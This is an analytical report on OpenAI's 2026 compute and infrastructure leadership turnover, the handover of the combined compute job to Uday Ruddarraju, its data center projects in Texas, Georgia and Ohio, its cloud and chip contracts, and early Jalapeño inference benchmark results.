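On 9 April 2026, Gardizy reported in The Information that three senior people who had helped launch Stargate were leaving. Hoeschele had already left, and Anuj Saharan and Shamez Hemani had told colleagues that they would leave too. Saharan held a senior post in the compute organization, and Hemani worked on business development and planning for compute.

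In a statement quoted in Munene's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*, OpenAI thanked all three by name. It also pointed to Katti's recent appointment. According to Munene, the company did not intend to replace Hoeschele directly, and other managers might take over parts of his work.

Later accounts disagree about who left with him. Constantin wrote in October that Hoeschele went to Meta with two colleagues, and that Data Center Dynamics names them as Heyde and Hemani. That account omits Saharan. The April account is more reliable, because The Information got it from people with direct knowledge and OpenAI then confirmed the three names. Saddock already had Heyde's job in March, so Heyde had left at least three weeks earlier. The October account probably combines two separate departures.

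Reports also differ on where the three went. Munene wrote that they were all joining the same startup, which nobody had identified. But a day after The Information's story, Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) cited sources who said the new employer was Meta. Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* also names Meta, but it adds little independent support because it takes the news from another outlet. Bloomberg's version is specific, and Constantin was still giving it six months later, so Meta is almost certainly right. Whether Heyde returned there too is uncertain.

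Meta had good reason to want them, since it planned to spend up to $135 billion on capital investment in 2026. In March it had also considered leasing the Abilene expansion site that OpenAI and Oracle had just given up.

### What Katti did with the job

Katti remained in charge of Stargate through the summer. He controlled the program's pace and made further agreements with suppliers such as Amazon's cloud business, according to the Chinese news item *OpenAI算力业务负责人据悉将离职* (东方财富网, 2026). Besides the Georgia campus, he oversaw a very large project in Ohio with Nvidia and the power developer SB Energy.

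In July Katti also took on GPT-Infra, a new OpenAI business that applies the company's models to infrastructure work such as chip design. Ruddarraju became CTO, Compute, the same month. He now led the engineering side, while Katti dealt with partners.

### Chris Malone's exit

Gardizy, by then at The Wall Street Journal, broke the news of Malone's departure on 24 August 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bloomberg the same day, according to The Next Web. She had also written the March and April reports, so much of what outsiders know about these changes comes from one reporter and her unnamed sources.

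Malone had been at OpenAI for 17 months. He used to report to Brockman, but the Journal found that he had been moved under Katti, a vice president. TechRadar dates the move to some weeks before his departure and treats it as a sign that he would leave. The move may well have happened earlier. If it was part of the March reorganization, which put Katti above all the group leaders, Malone stayed for another five months.

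OpenAI had also divided Malone's work among others before he left. According to TechRadar, Ruddarraju led the data center team, Brent Mayo ran construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov led data center engineering. Neither OpenAI nor Malone gave a reason for his exit, and he did not say where he was going.

OpenAI did not address Malone himself in its statement, but said it had "a strong, deeply experienced data center team in place, with clear leadership", as Outlook Business quotes it from CNBC. The press printed two versions of the statement's preceding sentence. In one, OpenAI had reorganized its infrastructure organization "earlier this year", which fits March, and in the other it had "recently reorganized", which better fits the summer changes. Fortune (2026) writes that Malone had done the reorganizing, probably by mistake.

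### The "unnamed" chief technology officer

The Journal's story also said that OpenAI had appointed a chief technology officer to lead computing capacity. The Next Web noted that neither the Journal nor Bloomberg named this person, and said the name would be the first thing to watch for. A week later, TechRadar reported that Malone's work had gone to Ruddarraju, Mayo and Lazarov "plus an unnamed CTO".

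The unnamed officer was Ruddarraju, not a fourth person, as Constantin confirmed in October. Ruddarraju had announced his title on LinkedIn in July, and Kulkarni had reported it on 19 July, five weeks before Malone's exit became public. Oladimeji got it right on 26 August. Constantin wrote that OpenAI "would not name" him in August, which makes his role sound secret when it was already public. Reporters on the data center story seem to have missed the Indian coverage of his promotion.

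Because of the mistake, TechRadar's readers would have seen Ruddarraju as one of several managers below a mysterious new chief. In fact he held the technical title and led the data center team, so he already had much of the job that OpenAI would give him in October.

### From renting to leasing

The Journal reported that OpenAI was also reviving some data center projects, particularly ones that involved leasing whole facilities, under leaders other than Malone. 界面新闻's *OpenAI数据中心项目高管克里斯·马龙已离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's statement on Malone did not mention leasing.

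OpenAI had been moving from its original plan towards rented servers since 2025. Compared with renting servers, leasing a whole facility was a step back towards building, because the tenant usually has to arrange the chips and their installation itself or with a partner. The Next Web and TechRadar gave much the same reading of the news, as a move from construction to procurement, but that would be true if OpenAI had still been relying on its original plan.

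Some confusion comes from the word "lease." In March, several outlets wrote that OpenAI would "lease" capacity from cloud companies, meaning it would rent servers. Readers who remembered those stories could easily have assumed the August news was also about renting servers.

Evidence of the new approach was already public. On 17 August, a week before the Journal's story, Nvidia agreed to guarantee payments for the Ohio campus that OpenAI was going to lease. With the Georgia project, OpenAI was now building, leasing and renting at the same time. OpenAI had also raised its forecast for compute spending by 2030 again, from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, according to 财联社's *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职 高管接连出走引发关注* (2026).

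This mixture needs a different staff from the one OpenAI had in March, because leased and self-built sites require more engineers to design the electrical systems, install the racks and get the machines working. Ruddarraju's team had that experience, and the return to leasing may help explain why his part of the organization grew.

### Instability, or replacement before a listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. It was valued at $852 billion. Some investors told reporters that they were worried by the number of executives leaving.

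TechRadar cites a Business Insider tally of 13 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 up to 21 August, and counts Malone as the fourteenth. The Next Web counts seven senior people gone or replaced since April. Most of the departures had nothing to do with data centers, and Simo stepped down because of a chronic illness. Neither tally includes a comparison with companies of similar size, so neither can show that OpenAI's turnover was unusual.

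Brockman said that it was not "actually that atypical" and argued that OpenAI was so much in the spotlight that every exit "gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". Outlook Business credits the remark to CNBC, and TechRadar credits it to the Journal. He made it in the week before Malone's exit became public, according to 财联社, so he was not responding to that news, although many articles about Malone present the remark as a response.

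He may be right about the company as a whole, but the argument is less convincing for infrastructure. Heyde, Hoeschele, Hemani, Saharan and Malone all left within about eight months, which is a lot for one department however closely the press is watching. The Next Web points out that a data center program depends on individuals' relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders. A new sales chief can take over within a few months, while an application for a grid connection can run for years.

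Earlier in August, Axios wrote that deliberate strategy explained the recent changes better than the usual competition for AI staff, and that Brockman was building a team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One of its sources called the exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. TechRadar says that Brockman denied this account, but his remark about the spotlight doesn't contradict it, because a company can replace its managers on purpose and still get more attention than others for doing so.

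This is weak evidence about the data center staff. Axios was writing about sales, operations and safety executives, before the news about Malone, and its sources were anonymous. People close to a company preparing to sell shares also have an interest in describing its departures as planned.

The change of strategy is a better explanation for the spring exits. Heyde and Hoeschele had worked on a plan for OpenAI to have its own data centers, and the company gave it up. Hoeschele and two of his colleagues then went to a competitor that was spending heavily on that kind of work. People in their position might leave even if no one pushed them out and there was no general disorder at the company. The timing also fits, since the reorganization and all four exits came before the June filing.

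Malone's departure looks more like a planned replacement. Before he left, OpenAI had put a manager between him and Brockman, promoted Ruddarraju and given Malone's work to other people. It is still unclear whether the company wanted him to go or he decided that too little of his job remained. Katti's decision to leave, announced in October, is harder to explain as part of a plan, because OpenAI had put him over the three groups only seven months earlier.

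## What the combined job covers from October 2026

Katti announced on LinkedIn on Wednesday, 14 October 2026, that "after an incredible year at OpenAI" he had "decided to move on to build something new", as Kumar reports. His last day was to be 15 November, after which he would advise the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Ruddarraju would replace him and lead the overall compute organization. Ruddarraju had been CTO, Compute for three months, and the reports mention a larger job but no new title.

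Katti gave no other reason for leaving, and this one is believable because he had co-founded two companies, Kumu Networks and Uhana, before he joined Intel. He was also chief executive of Uhana, now part of VMware, which made software that used AI to monitor and tune mobile phone networks. In his post he wrote that AI was "reshaping the entire computing stack" and that he wanted to combine what he had learned about chips, data centers, energy and financing. He didn't name a company or a product, and no name seems to have become public by early December.

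Much of Katti's post lists what he was handing over. He wrote that OpenAI had "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" in the past year. Even ten gigawatts would be more than eight times what the eight buildings at Abilene draw at full load. His examples include sites in Ohio and Georgia and Amazon's Trainium AI chip, so the total evidently mixes whole facilities with rented servers. "Secured" means contracted, and large sites take two to three years to build, so much of this capacity cannot be running yet. Ruddarraju has to get it into service. Katti also named nine partners, including Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and Google.

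Ruddarraju told Bloomberg the same day that Katti had "done an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships", according to Constantin. He expected a smooth handover and said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side. He already had most of the engineering and took on the commercial deals in October. His remark about the commercial side is the best public evidence of that change.

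### Who runs each part

Katti had been in charge of all three compute groups since March, but by August Ruddarraju was leading the data center team. Constantin writes that OpenAI put "compute and infrastructure" under one executive, which suggests a clearer earlier division between the two than there was. The table shows who does what after the October change.

| Part of the job | Who runs it | Did Ruddarraju have it before October? | How firm the evidence is |
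|---|---|---|---|
| Data center design | Spas Lazarov | Probably, as leader of the data center team | Good on Lazarov's role, thin on whom he reported to |
| Construction and delivery | Brent Mayo | Probably, for the same reason | Good on Mayo's role, thin on whom he reported to |
| Cluster operation | Ruddarraju; Nick Saddock took over the facilities group in March | Yes for the computing systems, unclear for the facilities | Good for Ruddarraju; Saddock's role may have changed since March |
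| Capacity planning | Not public | In part | Weak, and mostly inference |
| Deals with cloud, chip and power companies | Business leaders who worked under Katti | No | Good on the transfer, but their names are not public |

Oladimeji and TechRadar agree about Lazarov and Mayo. Both articles appeared within eight days of The Wall Street Journal's story on Malone's exit, so they may well depend on the same reporting. TechRadar lists Ruddarraju, Mayo and Lazarov side by side as the people who had taken over Malone's work, so Mayo and Lazarov may have reported to Katti rather than Ruddarraju in August. This matters less since October, because Ruddarraju now runs the whole organization. Neither Kumar nor Constantin mentions a new job for Mayo or Lazarov.

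Lazarov has by far the longest record in the physical side of the work. He spent 26 years at General Electric, where he held posts including director of critical power systems engineering, and then nearly 11 years at Apple, overseeing data center operations in North America, Europe and Asia, according to PWS. Critical power systems keep a building running when its normal supply fails. He joined OpenAI as a member of the technical staff in May 2025, when Brockman was hiring several people for physical infrastructure. Ruddarraju has worked mostly on software and clusters since his career began at eBay in 2013, so he presumably depends on Lazarov for much of the electrical design.

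Mayo, like Ruddarraju, is a former xAI executive. His work must differ from site to site. On a campus it builds itself, OpenAI has to hire and manage the contractors. At a leased site, the owner does that, and OpenAI's staff mainly need to check construction progress and get the racks installed.

Ruddarraju has handled cluster operation longer than any other part of the job. It was his field at xAI and in his first OpenAI job, as head of compute and infrastructure. Entrepreneur India's *5 Things to Know About Uday Ruddarraju* lists GPU clusters, networking, storage, distributed systems and hardware optimization among his duties as CTO, Compute. Saddock took over the separate work of looking after the buildings in March, but the reports from August and October don't mention him.

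It is less clear whether the combined job includes capacity planning. The compute organization draws up OpenAI's infrastructure roadmap and ensures the company can train and serve its models, according to a CNBC report that Kumar cites. Someone therefore has to decide how much capacity of each kind to order, years before anyone knows the demand. Hemani worked on this until he left in April, and OpenAI has not publicly named a successor. Ruddarraju was at least involved by July, when, according to The South First, he wrote of "a very exciting compute ramp and roadmap coming up".

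Ruddarraju probably does not decide the mix of computing systems alone. Finance chief Friar's department surely has a say, since it has to find the money. In August, Friar wrote OpenAI's fullest public account of its compute strategy, explaining that the company uses premium systems "where capability matters most" and more economical ones where scale and cost matter more. Staff therefore have to estimate how much future work will fall into each category. If they get it wrong, either expensive chips end up doing routine work or researchers run short of them.

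Ruddarraju was not previously in charge of the deals. Until April, Hoeschele ran the commercial team, Ecosystems and Partnerships for Industrial Compute, which staff called Epic. It handled the cloud agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, according to iTiger. Constantin reports that the business leaders under Katti are keeping their jobs, but does not name them. The people who took on the leasing projects in August and those who negotiate for electricity are also unnamed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who is handling the organization's most expensive contracts, or how long those people have been at the company.

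### The reporting line

OpenAI has not said publicly whom Ruddarraju reports to. Brockman is the most likely answer, because Katti reported to him. Fortune (2025) also described Brockman as leading the whole infrastructure build-out and turning the plans of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, into hardware and investment.

However, that description dates from November 2025, and Brockman took over OpenAI's products in April 2026. He could have passed infrastructure to someone else to make room, though neither Kumar nor Constantin indicates that he did. It is unclear whether Ruddarraju reported to Katti or directly to Brockman between July and October. The October change removed a layer of management above him if he reported to Katti, or joined two departments that had been equals if he reported to Brockman.

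### GPT-Infra, chips and products

One of Katti's responsibilities did not go to Ruddarraju: GPT-Infra, the business that applies OpenAI's models to work such as chip design. Katti had run it since July, and Constantin reports that it passed to Richard Ho, OpenAI's chip chief. In his farewell post, Katti wrote that GPT-Infra had needed only three months to become "a real business with customers and partners", but he gave no revenue figures and named no customers.

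Ho was an obvious choice because a customer who wants to design chips with OpenAI's models would naturally want to talk to the person who has done it. As vice president of hardware, he led the team that made Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip, and he discusses the use of AI in that work with Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026), published two weeks before the handover, reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time and that other companies in the industry had already come to ask how.

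GPT-Infra also sells a service to outsiders, while Ruddarraju's compute staff obtain and run capacity for OpenAI itself. If he had kept both, he would have had to choose between customers' projects and late data centers whenever he was short of engineers.

The work on chip design continued after the transfer. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, about circuits in Jalapeño that its models had improved. The models had also improved RISC-V processor cores, which are based on an open standard that anyone may use to design a chip. OpenAI was applying the same method to hardware from AMD, which also supplies it with chips. Ruddarraju's team may therefore be negotiating prices with AMD while OpenAI's engineers help AMD improve its products, and someone has to coordinate the two discussions.

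Chip design stays with Ho. In March he reported to Brockman, outside Katti's organization, and nothing suggests that this changed in October. In practice, his work overlaps with Ruddarraju's. Friar writes that OpenAI develops the model, the serving software, the chip, the memory and the network together. Ruddarraju's engineers work on networks for large clusters, and the finished chips need racks, power and cooling. Ho's team has to tell the data center designers early how much heat a new chip will give off. Assuming that both men report to Brockman, nobody below him is in charge of all of OpenAI's hardware, even after the October change.

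OpenAI's products are outside the job too. ChatGPT, the developer platform and the company's planned devices all use the capacity that Ruddarraju provides, but the spokesperson's statement did not give him authority over them. OpenAI has not said how the compute organization and the product teams divide responsibility for the software that connects the products to that capacity. This software receives a user's request, sends it to a suitable model and returns the answer. The compute organization must run some of it, because it has to make sure that OpenAI can serve its models.

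### The case for one head of engineering and deals

A data center contract settles many engineering questions long before anyone installs a chip. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI leases a hall with room for 1,000 racks, and the owner fits power lines and cooling pipes for 130 kilowatts per rack, or 130 megawatts in all. Two years later, the best chips come in racks that need 260 kilowatts. The hall has enough electricity for 500 of them, but each position can supply and cool only 130 kilowatts. None of the new racks can run at full power until somebody replaces the lines and pipes, and OpenAI owes rent in the meantime.

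An engineer at the negotiations could have asked for bigger pipes at the start or the right to refit the hall later, either of which would have raised the price a little. A negotiator whose boss judges contracts by cost per megawatt has good reason to give up both, while someone who will also have to run the racks is more likely to pay for them.

Networks raise the same problem. MRC, the protocol that keeps OpenAI's training jobs running through network faults, needs particular network cards and switches. Oracle owns the computing equipment at Abilene, so OpenAI had to agree on the design with Oracle.

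Engineering also affects the price OpenAI can get. Friar argues that keeping "credible choice across providers" helps the company hold prices down. A threat to move work to another supplier is credible only if the models already run well on that supplier's chips. Tom's Hardware reports, for example, Amazon's claim that Trainium costs 30% to 40% less than equivalent Nvidia hardware on certain workloads, but adds that the software for a new chip takes years to mature. To use that saving as a bargaining point, a company has to put engineers on the software well before the talks begin. That is easier to arrange if the same person controls both the engineers' time and the negotiations.

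OpenAI also has many agreements to coordinate. The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI's large projects each involve different companies on different terms, and that somebody has to fit them all into one plan. For example, a delay in Georgia might be tolerable if OpenAI could rent more servers from a cloud company for six months, but only someone who knows both the building schedule and the cloud contracts can judge that quickly.

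Engineers and negotiators therefore have to work closely together, but they don't necessarily need the same boss. Two department heads could review every large contract jointly. Another advantage of having two is that Brockman would hear about their disagreements. If the head of engineering wanted a more adaptable building and the head of partnerships wanted a cheaper one, they would have to take the dispute to him. A single head can settle the matter alone, and his superiors might never find out what the company gave up.

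Katti had been in charge of both design and partnerships since March, so OpenAI had already put them under one person before October. Unlike Katti, Ruddarraju has run very large clusters himself. This experience should help most at sites that OpenAI designs or leases whole, such as those in Georgia and Ohio, where its own staff have to work with the pipes and power lines specified in the contract. It matters less for rented servers, because the cloud company designs the building and has to deal with its faults.

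### Dependence on one person

Heads of infrastructure at OpenAI have not stayed long. Malone left after 17 months, and Katti left after a year, having run the three groups for only eight months. A campus takes about three years to build, so at that rate two or three people would be in charge of it before it was finished.

Such turnover harms data centers more than sales because, as The Next Web wrote when Malone left, the relationships with utilities and planners belong to individuals. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so usually have to disclose such dependence on particular people as a risk. Putting both the engineers and the negotiators under Ruddarraju increases that risk, since his departure would leave both groups without a leader.

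When Malone left, a spokesperson answered a similar worry by saying that OpenAI's data center team had "the technical expertise to execute our plans", according to a CNBC report quoted by Outlook Business. That claim is reasonable, since Lazarov and Mayo run design and construction between them. If Ruddarraju left, work at the sites would probably continue much as before for at least some months. But when OpenAI gave that answer in August, Katti still ran the organization, and seven weeks later he was leaving too.

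Before Katti resigned, Brockman said that the variety and resilience of OpenAI's management make the company stronger despite the departures, according to Sina's *入职约1年：OpenAI基础设施与AI算力负责人卡蒂离职* (2026), a Chinese report on the handover. New managers can benefit a company, as Ruddarraju's promotion shows, but Brockman's view offers little reassurance to a utility that has to deal with its third contact in two years.

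### A record mainly in engineering

According to Morris, Ruddarraju's posts at Robinhood and xAI were all in engineering. No published account of his career mentions him negotiating a large lease, a power contract or a chip purchase. He may have had a part in such deals at xAI, where his staff had to get equipment very quickly, but there is no public evidence of it. His remark to Bloomberg about spending more time on commercial work implies that he had not been doing much of it.

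Katti was better prepared for this part of the job. He had built and run his own companies and managed a large business at Intel, though he is often described as an academic. The difference matters because of the sums in OpenAI's contracts. A bad clause in a 15-year lease may cost money every month until the lease ends, whereas a good engineer can find and replace a bad cable in an afternoon.

OpenAI has three reasonable answers. The business leaders under Katti are staying, so Ruddarraju does not have to draft or negotiate every agreement himself. Katti has already signed for a lot of capacity, and the main task for the next two years is to get it built and working, which suits an engineer better than a dealmaker. Katti will also be available for advice.

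The continuity of the business leaders is the most useful of these, though it is hard to assess without their names. The argument about signed contracts is only partly right. OpenAI still expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute by 2030, so there will be many new agreements, and the existing ones will need changes whenever a site is late or a new chip arrives. Katti's advice will probably be most useful in the first few months, while he still remembers what each partner wanted and why OpenAI agreed to it. Kumar mentions no end date for the arrangement. It could become awkward if Katti's new company is in the compute business, because he might then be buying from, selling to or competing with the partners whose contracts he is helping Ruddarraju manage.

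## The data centers and capacity contracts he took over

Only one of the large campuses that Ruddarraju took over in October 2026, in Abilene, Texas, is known to be running. The two largest, in Ohio and Georgia, will not open before 2028, and neither has all the permits it needs.

The table lists the main projects as of early December. The Pike County figure is IT power (computing equipment only), while the figures for Georgia, Abilene and the other Stargate sites are facility power.

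| Place or supplier | Planned power | Who builds or owns it | What OpenAI does | First operation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe put up the buildings; Oracle owns the chips | Rents | 2025 | Running; expansion dropped |
| Six other US Stargate sites | About 8 GW together | Oracle, SoftBank and their developers | Mostly rents or leases | None by April 2026 | In development; steel going up in Wisconsin since March |
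| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW | OpenAI | Builds | 2028, if on time | Preliminary site plan approved; more approvals needed |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW (IT) | SB Energy | Leases | 2028, if on time | Lease signed; permits and county terms unfinished |
| Amazon (Trainium chips) | 2 GW | Amazon | Rents | Not public | Under contract |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | Cerebras | Rents | 2026 | Partly in service; the rest due by 2028 |
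| Stargate UK | About 0.09 GW | Nscale | Would rent | None | Paused in April 2026 |

### Abilene and the 1.2-gigawatt limit

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the Abilene campus to 2 gigawatts. They dropped the plan in March 2026, and OpenAI's use of the site is now limited to 1.2 gigawatts, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset*.

The 1.2-gigawatt limit did not affect anything already under construction. At full load, the existing campus's eight buildings would use about 1.18 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts each. OpenAI gave up another 0.8 gigawatts next door, enough for about 275,000 of its current GPUs at 2.9 kilowatts each.

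OpenAI said it had "considered expanding it further" but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Bloomberg's sources had also mentioned financing. Both explanations may be true, since trouble with lenders at one site is a good reason to consider others.

The limit matters most for training, because distance slows the exchange of results between GPUs and engineers prefer to keep a run on one campus. Until Georgia or Ohio opens, OpenAI can use at most Abilene's roughly 400,000 GPUs for a training run on a single Stargate campus, unless one of the other six sites turns out larger.

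In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that Abilene was "operating at scale" and training its most advanced models, but did not say how many of the eight buildings were in use. Epoch AI's estimate of how much was in use rose from about half the campus in April to all eight buildings in November.

Stargate's six other US sites are in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. Their power arrangements differ. In Michigan, Oracle and the developer Related Digital will buy electricity from the local utility, DTE Energy, and the project will pay for new batteries, according to AiNews. In Milam County, SB Energy plans to build power plants and storage to supply most of the campus.

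### Georgia

Project Camellia, in Effingham County near Savannah, is "the first where we're going in at the ground level," OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*. At the earlier Stargate sites, OpenAI joined projects that other companies were building. The Camellia campus would take up 1,400 acres of an industrial park and is not part of Stargate, according to Spiess.

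The reported 3.2 gigawatts is the power OpenAI is contracting to buy from Georgia Power, for delivery in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). That is roughly the output of three reactors at Plant Vogtle, a nuclear station in Georgia. By Epoch AI's ratio, a site needs 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment, which leaves about 2.3 gigawatts for the equipment in Georgia, compared with 0.8 gigawatts in Abilene.

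Reports of the Georgia site's cost differ. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center*, and the Effingham Herald put it at $20 billion, while Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, and Constantin put it at $30 billion. Neither figure can include the chips. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would come to about $27 billion for the site. With servers and networking, it would cost nearly $90 billion.

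Constantin's description of Georgia as the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself is right about who is in charge but premature about the design. In July, OpenAI wrote that significant work remained on "infrastructure, project phasing, design, financing, and operating model". Ruddarraju therefore took over a site whose most important engineering decisions may still be open. Lehane says OpenAI wants a building in which it can replace the main computing components as technology changes. Such a building would help avoid the problem of new racks needing more power and cooling than an old hall can supply.

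OpenAI has also promised that the campus will cut its power use at times of high demand before residential customers are affected. The people who write scheduling software will have to do part of this work. They can send users' requests to another site fairly easily, but a training run has to slow down or save its work and stop. The more of the campus OpenAI uses for training, the more computing time it will lose by keeping the promise.

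The project has received two official approvals. In August, staff of Georgia's utility regulator approved the power contract and added protections for other customers (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). On 17 November, Effingham County's commissioners approved a preliminary site plan while residents protested, and postponed until January a decision on a moratorium on future data centers (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*). The vote on the plan was unanimous, but OpenAI needs more approvals before it can build (Statesboro Herald, 2026, *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes*).

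Data centers also face opposition outside Georgia. A week before OpenAI announced the project, New York's governor signed an order aimed at a one-year halt to new data centers by large technology companies. Lehane told the news site Axios that companies would get approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities" (*OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026).

### Ohio: 8 gigawatts or 10

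The Ohio campus is in Pike County, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate it, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) announced the lease on 17 August and put the capacity at about 8 gigawatts of IT power.

The 10-gigawatt figure refers to new power generation. In March, before the campus had a tenant, federal officials described both a 10-gigawatt data center and up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Some reporters still used 10 gigawatts for the campus after the lease, including Deutscher (2026) in August, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* lists 8 gigawatts for the equipment OpenAI will use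 and about 10 gigawatts of generation to supply the campus.

The two numbers are consistent. At Epoch AI's ratio, 8 gigawatts of equipment would need 11.2 gigawatts at the site's boundary. New plants would provide about 10 gigawatts, and existing power lines would serve most of the first phase.

Kumar quotes Katti listing "Ohio" and "Portsmouth" separately among the past year's projects. Portsmouth is almost certainly the Pike County campus. The old enrichment plant there was called the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, after a nearby city, and the developers call their project PORTS. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* also uses the name "Portsmouth Site". "Ohio" may refer to the Stargate site at Lordstown, in the northeast of the state, or Katti may have named the same project twice. Either way, the 8 gigawatts count only once toward the list's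 total.

Proposed terms that Pike County (2026) published on 18 November allow for up to 17 buildings. If all 17 are built and share the 8 gigawatts equally, each will hold about 470 megawatts of computing equipment, more than four times as much as a building at Abilene.

### From lease to running servers in Ohio

The Ohio project's developers have published dates for most of the steps from contract to working capacity, so the project illustrates how long the process can take.

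| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Federal officials and the developers announce the campus |
| June 2026 | The project enters a federal program that coordinates permits |
| 17 August 2026 | OpenAI signs the lease |
| Late December 2026 | Target for key parts of the federal environmental review |
| First quarter of 2027 | Planned start of construction on the first gas plant |
| 2028 | First 800 megawatts for OpenAI |
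| Third quarter of 2028 | First gas plant begins operating in stages |
| 2032 | Last buildings finished |

Even if nothing goes wrong, OpenAI will wait between 16 and 28 months from signing the lease for the first tenth of the capacity, and about six years for the rest. The first phase can open relatively early because it mostly uses existing power lines. Later phases need new power plants and about 50 miles of new 765,000-volt transmission line, which the utility AEP will build. Ohio's Power Siting Board still has to approve the line.

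Power generation is further behind. The long-term plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants, but the plant now going through the permit process would supply only about 2 gigawatts. After cooling and electrical losses, that is enough for perhaps 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, which with the first phase would bring the campus to about 2.2 gigawatts. The remaining 5.8 gigawatts depend on plants at an earlier stage of planning.

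In July, local reporters found that Ohio's environmental agency considered a water-quality permit application incomplete and wanted more information about wetlands and endangered species. The agency had not refused the permit, and most large projects face similar requests, but each gas plant, power line and group of buildings needs its own approvals.

Pike County had no final agreement in November, when it released a proposal for public comment. The proposal gives 2026 as the expected start of construction, though about six weeks of the year remained. According to OpenAI's announcement, the development is conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start to pay only as finished capacity becomes available, so the main harm from a delay would be lost computing power rather than wasted rent.

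If the first 800 megawatts arrived a year late, Ruddarraju would need to rent about as much capacity as Abilene provides for that year, or tell the researchers and product teams to manage without it.

### Capacity from the cloud companies

Katti and Friar have each published a list of partners, but neither gives contract sizes. Both include Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs. Katti also thanks Google, which Friar leaves out, so little is known about how much OpenAI rents there.

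Microsoft is the longest-standing of these suppliers, and Friar calls its computing capacity "foundational" to OpenAI's growth. Microsoft runs data centers it designed and builds some campuses for OpenAI. Oracle is involved mostly through Stargate, at Abilene and as a partner in Michigan and Wisconsin.

Amazon provides OpenAI with Nvidia GPU servers under a $38 billion contract from 2025. In February 2026, the companies added 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Trainium is the only chip Katti names among his projects.

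The contract with Cerebras is smaller, at 750 megawatts, but its chips return answers faster than ordinary GPUs. Cerebras puts the processing, the memory and the connections between them on one giant chip, so data has less distance to travel. OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement in January, with the capacity arriving in stages through 2028. By August some of it was serving customers. OpenAI offered a few of them an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*.

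AMD sells chips to OpenAI but does not run data centers for it. In October 2025 the two companies announced an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. A week later OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design.

Adding those 16 gigawatts to the data centers' capacity would count much of the same power twice, because the chips have to go in data centers. None of them can be installed at the Ohio campus, which OpenAI has agreed will house only Nvidia equipment. The rest of the Stargate and Georgia plans total about 12 gigawatts, including Abilene, which is already full of Nvidia chips. If both chip agreements still stand at their full size, OpenAI will have to find more sites or put a good part of the chips in other companies' data centers.

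### Jalapeño's measured results

Jalapeño is the first chip from OpenAI's work with Broadcom. According to OpenAI, Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into silicon and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

On 25 August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gave measurements from InferenceX, a public test of how well a system serves AI models. OpenAI used three openly available models and requests with roughly 8,000 input tokens (short pieces of text) and 1,000 output tokens. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on the first model and with the newer GB300 on the other two.

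| Model | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | Same, Nvidia | Time for one request, Jalapeño | Same, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

At its peak, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as the Nvidia system. OpenAI also gives far larger ratios, up to 104 times, at the fastest speed the Nvidia system can reach, but these are less useful because the Nvidia system serves very few users at that speed.

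The comparison depends on the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives the work done by each chip. On Kimi K2.5, for example:

Jalapeño: 18,195 × 0.7 ≈ 12,700 tokens per second

GB300: 11,862 × 1.4 ≈ 16,600 tokens per second

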